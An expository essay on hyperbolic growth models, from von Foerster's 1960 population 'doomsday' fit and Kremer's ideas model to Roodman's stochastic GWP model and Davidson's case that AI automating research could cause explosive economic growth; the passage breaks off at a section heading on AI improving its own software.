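# Hyperbolic growth models and the case for AI-driven explosive economic growth

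## How population growth was modelled as hyperbolic, and why the pattern broke

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before that date. Estimates of the human population from prehistory to about 1960 follow such a curve fairly closely, and some economists find a similar shape in gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

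The usual explanation is an ideas feedback loop, in which more people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The loop weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Economists have returned to it because AI systems might do the research and other work that a growing population once did. They debate the possibility of explosive growth, meaning GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. How seriously to take this possibility depends a good deal on what drove the old pattern and what ended it.

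### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers both kinds of growth. Let y be the size of a population or an economy:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B. The constant s sets the overall level of this rate. The exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the rate responds to size.

If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on size and growth is exponential: y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting size. Every doubling takes the same time, and y is finite at every date. A bank balance earning 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at $100 or $1 million.

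If B is above zero, integrating the equation gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and hits zero at the date t* = 1/(B·s·y₀^B). Since y is an inverse power of that quantity, y goes to infinity at the same moment:

y(t) = [B·s·(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

The term s·y₀^B is the growth rate at the start, so the time left until the singularity is 1/(B × the starting growth rate). With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, the singularity is 50 years away. The date is finite because each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. With B = 1, each takes half as long, so if the first takes 800 years, the whole infinite series takes 1,600. A smaller positive B postpones the singularity but does not remove it.

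### The doomsday paper of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this curve to the human population in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because the animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. That assumption yields the S-shaped logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and colleagues thought creatures that communicate might be an exception. They argued that animals that cannot talk play something close to a zero-sum game against each other, while people form coalitions, and in the limit the whole population acts as a single player in a two-person game against nature. A larger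 coalition is more versatile, so they expected the growth rate to rise with numbers. They wrote the growth rate as a constant times N^(1/k), where N is the population, which is the equation above with B = 1/k.

They offered little support for this step beyond pointing to the growth of cities and mass communication. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) criticises the paper for, among other things, its missing model and "suspicious simplicity".

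For data they searched the literature and found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, after throwing out figures that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave a singularity at 2026.87 ± 5.50 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so B was almost exactly 1. In full:

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%, which is small for a formula with three fitted numbers covering two thousand years. They also calculated that, with the same method and the evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does worse when run backwards. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which, as they pointed out, is far earlier than any estimate of the age of the universe.

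The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but an estimate with an error of five and a half years either way can't identify a particular day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster and colleagues were more serious about policy. They agreed with the optimists of their time that technology would keep people fed, as it had through several upheavals over two millennia. But they expected people to run out of space, and warned that their great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady, and cared less about the level than about finding a way to keep it constant. Because nobody wanted shorter lives, the mechanism had to work on births, which in 1960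 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They mentioned taxes on larger families and one-way space travel.

### How the forecast fared

The table compares the formula's population figures with the actual ones. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and the 2022 figure comes from *News just in* by the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026).

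| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth to next row, formula | Yearly growth to next row, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | | |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the doomsday formula predicted. The formula's figure matched the actual population around 1994, at about 5.6 billion people, and then quickly rose far above it. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion, but the actual population was just under 8 billion. The earlier excess explains some of the follow-ups that Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population*, such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987.

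It also explains why people date the failure so differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) has the divergence starting within a few years of the formula's publication, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to falter only around 1993. Both dates are defensible. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but by then the actual population was so far above the predicted one that it took another twenty years to fall below it. The growth rate is the better guide to the mechanism, because a hyperbolic model is a claim about growth rates.

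Doubling times show the same thing without fitting population levels. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that this meant a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. By Hart's dates, the population reached 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The first doubling took 121 years, compared with about 112 under the formula, and the second took 48, compared with 51. The third took 48 years again, as it would under exponential growth, when the formula implies 27.

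When the date arrived, the press mostly treated the forecast as a curiosity. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called it "dead wrong", with the population at about 8.3 billion and demographers in dozens of countries now worrying about too few births. Commentators disagreed about what the forecast was meant to show. Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", in *Science*, reviewed the paper's successes and its eventual failure. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the equation was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, who had discussed it with von Foerster, the aim was to show that it is hopeless to extrapolate a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself, and to prod people into acting. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for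 the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

Cohen is right about the equation, which has no term for choice. The 1960 text is closer to Rocha's reading, since its last page is about people taking control of their own fertility. But it does not predict that they will. Von Foerster and colleagues expected such control to be "extraordinarily difficult" and gave no reason why birth rates might fall without it.

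Later curve fits also disagree on the date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the singularity at 2052 ± 10 and interprets it as a change of regime, while *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the earlier hyperbola but projects a population peak in 2030. The forecast Hart cites puts the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century. The quoted error on a fitted date covers only the scatter of points around the chosen curve, not the larger risk that the curve is the wrong one. Without a mechanism behind the curve, there is little warning of that.

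### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in 1993. The model needs three assumptions.

First, people produce output from technology, their own labour and a fixed amount of land. With the quantity of land set to 1,

Y = A·P^α

where Y is output, A the level of technology, P the population and α a number below 1, roughly two-thirds. Because land is fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output, and income per person, A·P^(α−1), falls as people crowd in.

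The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above a subsistence level ȳ, population grows until income is back at ȳ. Setting income equal to ȳ and solving for population gives

P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore eventually leads to a larger population at the same standard of living. When α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

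The third assumption concerns ideas. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, a property economists call nonrivalry. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, then twice as many people make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer therefore made the growth rate of technology proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = g·P

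where g is research productivity per person. The second equation makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and so

(dP/dt)/P = [g/(1−α)]·P

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, the value von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting. The ideas feedback loop replaces the coalition against nature.

The model's prediction applies to the world as a whole, or to regions with no contact between them, and Kremer tested both. It does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire but uses technology that people all over the world invented.

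Kremer tested the relationship between world population and its growth rate using population estimates for 37 periods, starting a million years ago. In a straight-line fit to the full sample, yearly growth rises by half a percentage point for each extra billion people, and the intercept is indistinguishable from zero. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, using periods up to 1960 and giving longer periods more weight, the scale effect was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. That is more than ten standard errors from zero, the value that would mean exponential growth.

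The estimate is less decisive than it sounds. Four versions of it, with different weights and end dates, range from 0.91 to 1.43, and Kremer advised taking them "with a grain of salt". The early population figures are guesses based on archaeology. For some settings, a variable that rises exponentially with the calendar year can also explain growth in place of population, so the fit cannot by itself show that people caused the acceleration. It does show fairly firmly that growth accelerated. On Kremer's figures, growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, then 0.073% up to 1600, and it reached 2% in the 1960s.

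The regional test comes closer to showing whether larger populations cause faster technological progress. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the inhabited world. If the regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The last column below gives the densities that Kremer's equation predicts once its one free parameter is set to match the Old World.

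| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and bone needles, and could no longer make some bone tools their ancestors had used. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. Kremer calculated that if size had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, and the chance for all five would be 1 in 120.

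The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases, two of which are small islands. A big landmass also offers more plants and animals to domesticate, so land area could matter for reasons unrelated to the number of inventors. Australia and Tasmania have similar population densities despite a hundredfold difference in area. Kremer replies that the model predicts little difference at that scale, and that more than half of Australia is desert.

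The model fits the ranking of the regions better than the numbers. It predicts a population density for the Americas that is less than a sixth of the estimate. To match the Old World, it needs research productivity about six times higher than the regression implies. At that value, the Old World's 407 million people would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, and the singularity would have arrived some 73 years later. But Kremer's table shows world population growing by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer attributes part of the gap to poor estimates of the starting population and very limited contact across the Sahara, and acknowledges that the simple research equation may also be wrong. The regional evidence therefore supports a link from population to technology but provides little information about the exact exponent.

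### The demographic transition

In the simple model, population jumps at once to whatever level technology can support. Kremer's fuller version lets population adjust at a finite speed, and the model itself then predicts that hyperbolic growth will end. Technology improves faster and faster, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children, so population eventually can't keep up and income per person starts to climb. Extra money means more surviving children at low incomes but tends to mean fewer at high incomes, because parents' time becomes more valuable, women's wages rise relative to men's and education spreads. Once average income passes the level where this effect reverses, population growth falls.

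Demographers call the fall in birth rates as societies grow richer the demographic transition. In 1960 women had five children on average, and there were 32 births a year per 1,000 people. Hart puts the figures now at 2.2 children and 16 births. This is the halving that von Foerster and colleagues asked for. World population growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.8% in the 1980s, and averaged about 1.3% between 1990 and 2022. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) say that growth stopped accelerating and began to slow in about 1970, and suggest that rising education may have caused the change.

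The slowdown in population growth was already in the data by 1993, but it was not yet obvious. In Kremer's regression that gave longer periods more weight, a standard test found little evidence of a break at 1970. Kremer treated the slowdown as different in kind from earlier dips because he attributed it to rising income, and the earlier dips to wars and plagues. The growth rate has fallen for three more decades, which makes his judgement look right.

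The transition also changes what the research equation implies. The economist Charles Jones had proposed a more general version, in which existing knowledge can make the next discovery harder:

dA/dt = g·P^ψ·A^φ

Here ψ measures how research output responds to population, and φ measures how it responds to existing knowledge. Both equal 1 in Kremer's simple case. Under Malthusian conditions, the scale effect in this version is B = ψ − (1−φ)(1−α). If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, φ = 0. With ψ still equal to 1, B is about two-thirds and growth is still hyperbolic. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if ideas get a good deal harder to find, as long as better technology keeps increasing the population.

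If population instead grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on output, and φ is below 1, technology settles down to a constant growth rate of ψn/(1−φ). Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Steady progress needs a steadily growing number of researchers, and if population stops growing, progress eventually slows towards zero. The same research equation gives a singularity when output feeds back into the number of people looking for ideas, and exponential growth when it doesn't.

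World output shows a break at about the same time as population, though the standard graph can exaggerate it. On a hyperbolic path, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before the singularity, so a graph of one against the other, with both axes logarithmic, is a straight line. If the singularity date is set at 2020, the points for world output follow such a line for thousands of years, then level off around 1960. If the chosen date is 2100 instead, the most recent points bunch together, close enough to the rest that one straight line nearly fits them all. It is safer to plot doubling time against the size of the economy, which requires no choice of date. Hyperbolic growth is then a line of slope −B, and the recent points still level off.

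On this diagnosis, the loop broke because extra output no longer brings extra people, though people still find ideas and ideas still raise output. Ordinary machines did not repair it. A tractor does the work of many farmhands but does not produce ideas, so an economy that turns its surplus into tractors gets richer without getting more researchers. Sending a larger share of the population to university does add researchers, but only until the share can rise no further. If AI could do research, a richer economy could build more of it, and the number of researchers would again rise with output. Growth could then accelerate as it did before 1960 without any rise in births, if such systems could take over enough of the work.

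## Whether the long-run economic record points to a singularity

The idea that AI could restart accelerating growth looks more credible if acceleration was normal for ten thousand years and the decades since 1960 are the exception than if growth was roughly flat for most of that time and jumped once or twice for reasons that won't recur. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built the most careful statistical model of the view that acceleration was normal. When fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, the model reaches a singularity in about 2047.

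### Why curve fits mislead

After 1960, several researchers refined von Foerster's formula. In the 1990s the physicist Sergei Kapitsa added a time constant tied to the length of a human life, so that population levels off instead of going to infinity. Andrey Korotayev and colleagues fitted world output up to 1973 with a curve proportional to 1/(t* − t)², which corresponds to B = 0.5. They explained this by proposing that population rose as 1/(t* − t) while output per person above subsistence rose in proportion to population. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches, and dated the singularity to 2052 ± 10.

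Roodman complains that papers of this kind typically describe their methods loosely and give no standard errors. Another problem is that an ordinary curve fit treats the errors at different dates as independent, even when one event causes several of them. If a plague kills a third of the population in 1350, the population is below the fitted curve that year and still below it in 1400 and 1450, because later growth starts from a smaller base.

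Kremer avoided part of the problem by modelling growth rates instead of levels. But the gaps between observations range from a few years to hundreds of thousands of years, and his equation is not consistent across gaps of different lengths. A shock in one five-year period changes the starting point for the next, so two five-year steps do not add up to the ten-year step that his method assumes.

### Adding chance and depreciation

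Roodman's solution is to let shocks arrive continuously:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP, and the first term is the hyperbolic equation as before. The constant δ is the rate of loss from tools wearing out and people forgetting techniques. In the last term, dW is a tiny random push, drawn anew at every instant, and σ sets the strength of the pushes. Growth depends on Y, so each push has lasting effects, and a bad century delays later growth.

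Depreciation creates a threshold size. Without shocks, an economy that starts below it loses more than it adds and decays towards zero, while one that starts above it explodes. With shocks, either outcome is possible from any starting point.

The square root is there for convenience, because it allows the substitution X = Y^(−B). In the simple hyperbolic case, X falls to zero in a straight line. Here it fluctuates randomly as it falls, following an equation that financial economists already use, and its probability distribution has an exact formula. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. But B also determines how the shocks scale with the size of the economy, so the model may misjudge how random history was.

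The preferred data series has 36 points. Its figure for output in 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, the income that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as bare subsistence. The figure for 2019 is $73.6 trillion. Before 1500, Maddison gives income per person only for the years 1 and 1000, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption makes income fall after the Black Death, although historians think that average income in Europe rose. The oldest points get about a third of the weight of modern ones.

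### The 2047 result

The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so it is about 11 standard errors above zero. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that, in simulations starting from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. In the model, the probability that growth never explodes is about 10^−69.

That last figure assumes that the equation is right and its constants equal their best estimates, so it is not a forecast. Under those assumptions, the economy was so far above the threshold by 2019 that only an extremely unlikely run of bad shocks could stop it from exploding. The calculation leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong, which is far larger than the chance of such a run.

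The date moves by a decade or two with the choice of output data, and by much more if population replaces output:

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
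| Output from 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Ignoring shocks and depreciation, the time left before the singularity is roughly 1/(B × the growth rate). With B = 0.55 and growth of 3% a year, that is about 61 years. A singularity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019. But GWP grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. At that rate, the curve reaches infinity in the late 2060s.

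The model gives the earlier date because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone and ignores how fast the economy has grown recently. It treats half a century of slower-than-predicted growth as a series of random shocks, and projects an immediate return to the growth rate it predicts for a $74 trillion economy.

Roodman acknowledges this failure. In the fit to the whole series, actual output falls to a lower percentile of the predicted range at every observation from 1960 on. The model's predictions for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were too low. When Roodman used only data up to 1700 to predict 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though each prediction used all the earlier data. The model assumes that shocks are independent, which would mix high and low percentiles together, but there are three very high ones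 in a row and then, from 1990, four low ones.

Roodman nevertheless doubts that the recent slowdown refutes the model, because economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should be steady. Jones's explanation relies on steady population growth, but US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. This is a fair objection to Jones's theory but a weaker defence of the 2047 projection, because a model with output as its only variable can't represent the demographic transition. The projection therefore depends on extra output still bringing extra people, or something that does their work.

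### Explosion and collapse

Roodman takes the result mainly as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and does not expect output to become infinite. His argument for instability comes from a second model, which has several inputs and no random shocks.

Roodman's simplest example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Suppose that over a generation people invest enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation, investment adds 4 units to each input, raising each to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 42 × 42 = 1,764. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have gone 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

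Standard growth models get steady growth by assuming that technology and population grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. If every input instead depends on output, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy either explodes or decays. Ideas can get harder to find without preventing an explosion, as in Jones's version of Kremer's model, provided population still responds to output. In Roodman's illustrative version, an explosion is possible if the exponent that measures how past discoveries affect the return on research spending is above −9. Roodman's adaptation of a well-known pessimistic estimate for the United States is −3, which is above that threshold.

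When Roodman adds natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up, the simulated economy collapses. The growing stock of resources first brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the boom then exhausts the resources and output falls to almost nothing. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short, which the model does not allow. The simulation still shows that an economy can accelerate for thousands of years without heading for infinity. The record up to the boom would look much the same whether output was heading for infinity or collapse, so a good fit to past data cannot show which will happen.

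### Growth as a series of jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had offered a different reading of the same history in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Hanson treated the world economy as a combination of exponential processes, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast process that starts from almost nothing barely affects the total for a long time, then overtakes the slower one within a few of its own doublings, so overall growth speeds up in bursts. The foraging economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every thousand years and the industrial economy about every 15 years.

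This rival to the hyperbolic model also forecasts explosive growth. Farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and industry by a factor of about 65. A third jump of similar size would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson projected a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less" and thought the change could come within a century. Even a mode in which the economy doubled only every two years would end after forty years if it lasted twenty doublings. Roodman notes that a long enough series of such jumps would itself end in a singularity. But Hanson's projection rests on two past transitions, and the model does not explain why a third should happen.

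### How much the ancient data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also reviewed archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not used, and judged the best-grounded ones to be weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend, and thought that a one-off transition explained the record at least as well as hyperbolic growth did.

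Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied under Garfinkel's post, largely accepted the criticism of the data. The main sign of acceleration before 1500 is that population seems to have grown faster after the year 1 than before it, and that depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's growth rates are 0.037% a year before that date and 0.073% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, the rates become 0.041% and 0.048%, and most of the acceleration disappears. If it was twice the estimate, growth slowed after the year 1.

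Roodman's robustness test does not deal with this. It moves all the old figures in the same direction, and by similar proportions in 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so it hardly changes the growth between those dates. In the discussion, Garfinkel also reported a regression using only population data up to 1700. It estimated the scale effect at roughly −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero. Without the last three centuries, the population data aren't enough to distinguish hyperbolic growth from exponential growth.

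Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether growth is proportional to size (B = 1), when the important question is whether B is above zero, which is enough for a singularity. Roodman is right about this, and his own estimate of B for output is well below 1. But the regression up to 1700 is also inconclusive about whether B is above zero. His stronger objection was that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson specified how chance enters their account, which makes it hard to say what would count as a better fit. He also conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that these might all be in the past.

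Christiano still disagreed about which explanation to favour when the data are this poor. He argued that three exponentials need more parameters than one hyperbolic curve, and that after 1500, where the data are better, growth sped up over several centuries, which a smooth curve describes more naturally than a sudden switch. Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry could easily take centuries, and that maize and potatoes from the Americas gave Old World population a one-time boost during that period.

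They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between industrial and agrarian economies, including energy sources, schooling, financial institutions and organised research. Christiano objected that having many causes makes gradual change more likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, partly because some led to others. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, argues that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal together made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

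Better evidence from England gives some support to a transition. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimate, according to a Hoover Institution summary, that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 3% a decade, and by 4% a decade between 1760 and 1860. This looks more like a switch from no growth to a fairly steady rate than a gradual acceleration. But England is only one country, and the change came too early for the machines of the Industrial Revolution to have caused it.

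The evidence is consistent with either a smooth acceleration or a few jumps, and Garfinkel called the two at least comparably plausible. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's, had used the hyperbolic trend to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he concludes that most of his argument would survive in a weaker form if the trend turned out to be wrong. Hanson's jumps also make a dramatic speed-up conceivable this century, though Karnofsky admitted that there is no strong reason to expect the next jump to resemble the earlier ones. The theoretical case that automating research and production would cause explosive growth doesn't depend on ancient population figures, although a matching historical pattern would make it more convincing.

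### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Much of the historical case now rests on the Industrial Revolution. Income per person in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. Proponents argue that since growth once sped up about fifteenfold, a tenfold increase today should not seem outlandish.

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the ratio is misleading because the starting rate was so close to zero. Ten times 0.07% is 0.7%, and years with growth that high were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. Years with growth ten times the modern world average are much rarer. Clancy therefore measures the historical speed-up against the normal year-to-year variation in growth. Relative to today's variation, a speed-up of the same size would raise growth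 in the most advanced economies to about 2.8% a year, which is meaningfully faster than now but far below the 30% that defines explosive growth.

This is a good reason not to apply the factor of fifteen to the present. Clancy's measure is also limited, because a single good year is very different from a century of good years. People in 1700 had seen years of 0.7% growth, but not sustained growth at that rate. The 2.8% figure shows how large a repeat of the Industrial Revolution would be relative to ordinary fluctuations. It is not an upper limit on what a new technology could do, and we can learn little from those fluctuations about an economy that could build its own researchers.

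## How AI could bring back accelerating growth

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) works out what would happen if an economy could build AI systems to do its research. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether economics gave good reason to dismiss forecasts of extremely capable AI this century, and he concluded that it did not.

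### Davidson's argument

Davidson starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival. A second copy of every factory and office, staffed with equally skilled workers, would double output without any new inventions, so doubling technology as well would more than double output.

These increasing returns make growth accelerate only if extra output brings more of the inputs. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. For most of history, people, machines and ideas were all accumulable. Davidson puts the date when people stopped being accumulable at about 1880, before world population growth peaked, because birth rates in the richest countries began to fall then despite rising incomes. Machines and ideas remained accumulable, but their combined returns were too weak to keep growth accelerating, and growth in income per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

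AI could make labour accumulable again. Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Companies could then turn output into workers by building robots, and some of the robots could look for new ideas. This is the same feedback loop as in Kremer's model, except that higher output leads to more robots rather than more children.

Davidson weighed this account against the view that growth will stay near its recent rate. In the survey he relied on, every expert gave a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth explains the steady growth of the past century. If it does, economic growth should slow as population growth slows, and he expected this to happen without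 advanced AI. He also gave some weight to the view that we don't know why growth has changed greatly in the past, and so shouldn't rule out another large change.

He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Together these imply a more than 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100. The first estimate now looks too low. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that even the possibility of full automation of AI research within a few years deserves serious attention. The second is a judgement about economics, so AI progress alone does little to change it.

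### Benjamin Jones's review

The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Like Clancy later, he distrusted the argument that growth has risen tenfold before, since the ratio depends on a starting rate close to zero. In percentage points, growth has risen by only about three. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the starting rate, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30% growth, but it is little evidence that such growth is likely.

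Jones also asked what such growth would involve. Twenty-five years of 30% growth would make people about 700 times richer (he rounds this up to 1,000), whereas Americans today are only about 100 times above the starvation threshold. Davidson answered that much of the gain could come from goods that already exist. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at that rate. Jones called this a different argument, about catching up. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would fix that. Davidson thought that part of the problem was a shortage of skilled labour, and that AI could provide that labour.

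They also disagreed about political resistance. Jones expected workers and owners of old equipment to block changes that made their skills or assets worthless. Davidson thought this could cause long delays, but that it would be enough if one region allowed the changes, because others would copy it or fall far behind.

Jones's main objection was that the tasks AI can't do would hold back the rest. He calculated that infinite productivity at half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase, using what he took to be a standard value for how easily tasks replace one another. By the end Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. This narrows the disagreement, since Davidson's definition of explosive growth doesn't require it to last.

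### Growth when machines do the research

The mathematics starts from Charles Jones's research equation, here in the notation that recent work on AI uses:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

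(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ / A^β

The denominator rises as technology improves, so a constant growth rate requires L^λ to rise just as fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the growth rate of technology therefore settles at (λ/β)·n, which is the semi-endogenous result in the new notation.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a value of about 0.32 for λ/β in the US economy, taken from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year yields about 1.3% annual growth in technology. For technology to double without its growth rate falling, the number of researchers must grow about ninefold (2 to the power 1/0.32). A human population can't sustain that increase with every doubling for long.

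Now suppose machines can do every job, including research. Output no longer depends on the number of people:

Y = A·K

K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore, K grows at the rate s·A. Better technology therefore makes the workforce grow faster. When technology doubles, the machine stock grows twice as fast, so the next ninefold increase in researchers takes half as long. Each doubling of technology takes less time than the last, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. A higher β postpones that date, but no finite β eliminates it as long as more research effort still helps.

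This version assumes that doubling the machines doubles output, although land or raw materials might run short. If output is instead A·K^κ, with κ below 1, growth is hyperbolic when

κ + λ/β > 1

With λ/β at 0.32, κ has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the number of machines and AI workers would need to raise output by only about 60%. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not rule out explosive growth. The argument is weaker in assuming that the same exponents hold for a research workforce thousands of times larger than today's. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because adding researchers helps only to the extent that they can divide up the work and recombine the results. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably later.

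### AI that improves only its own software

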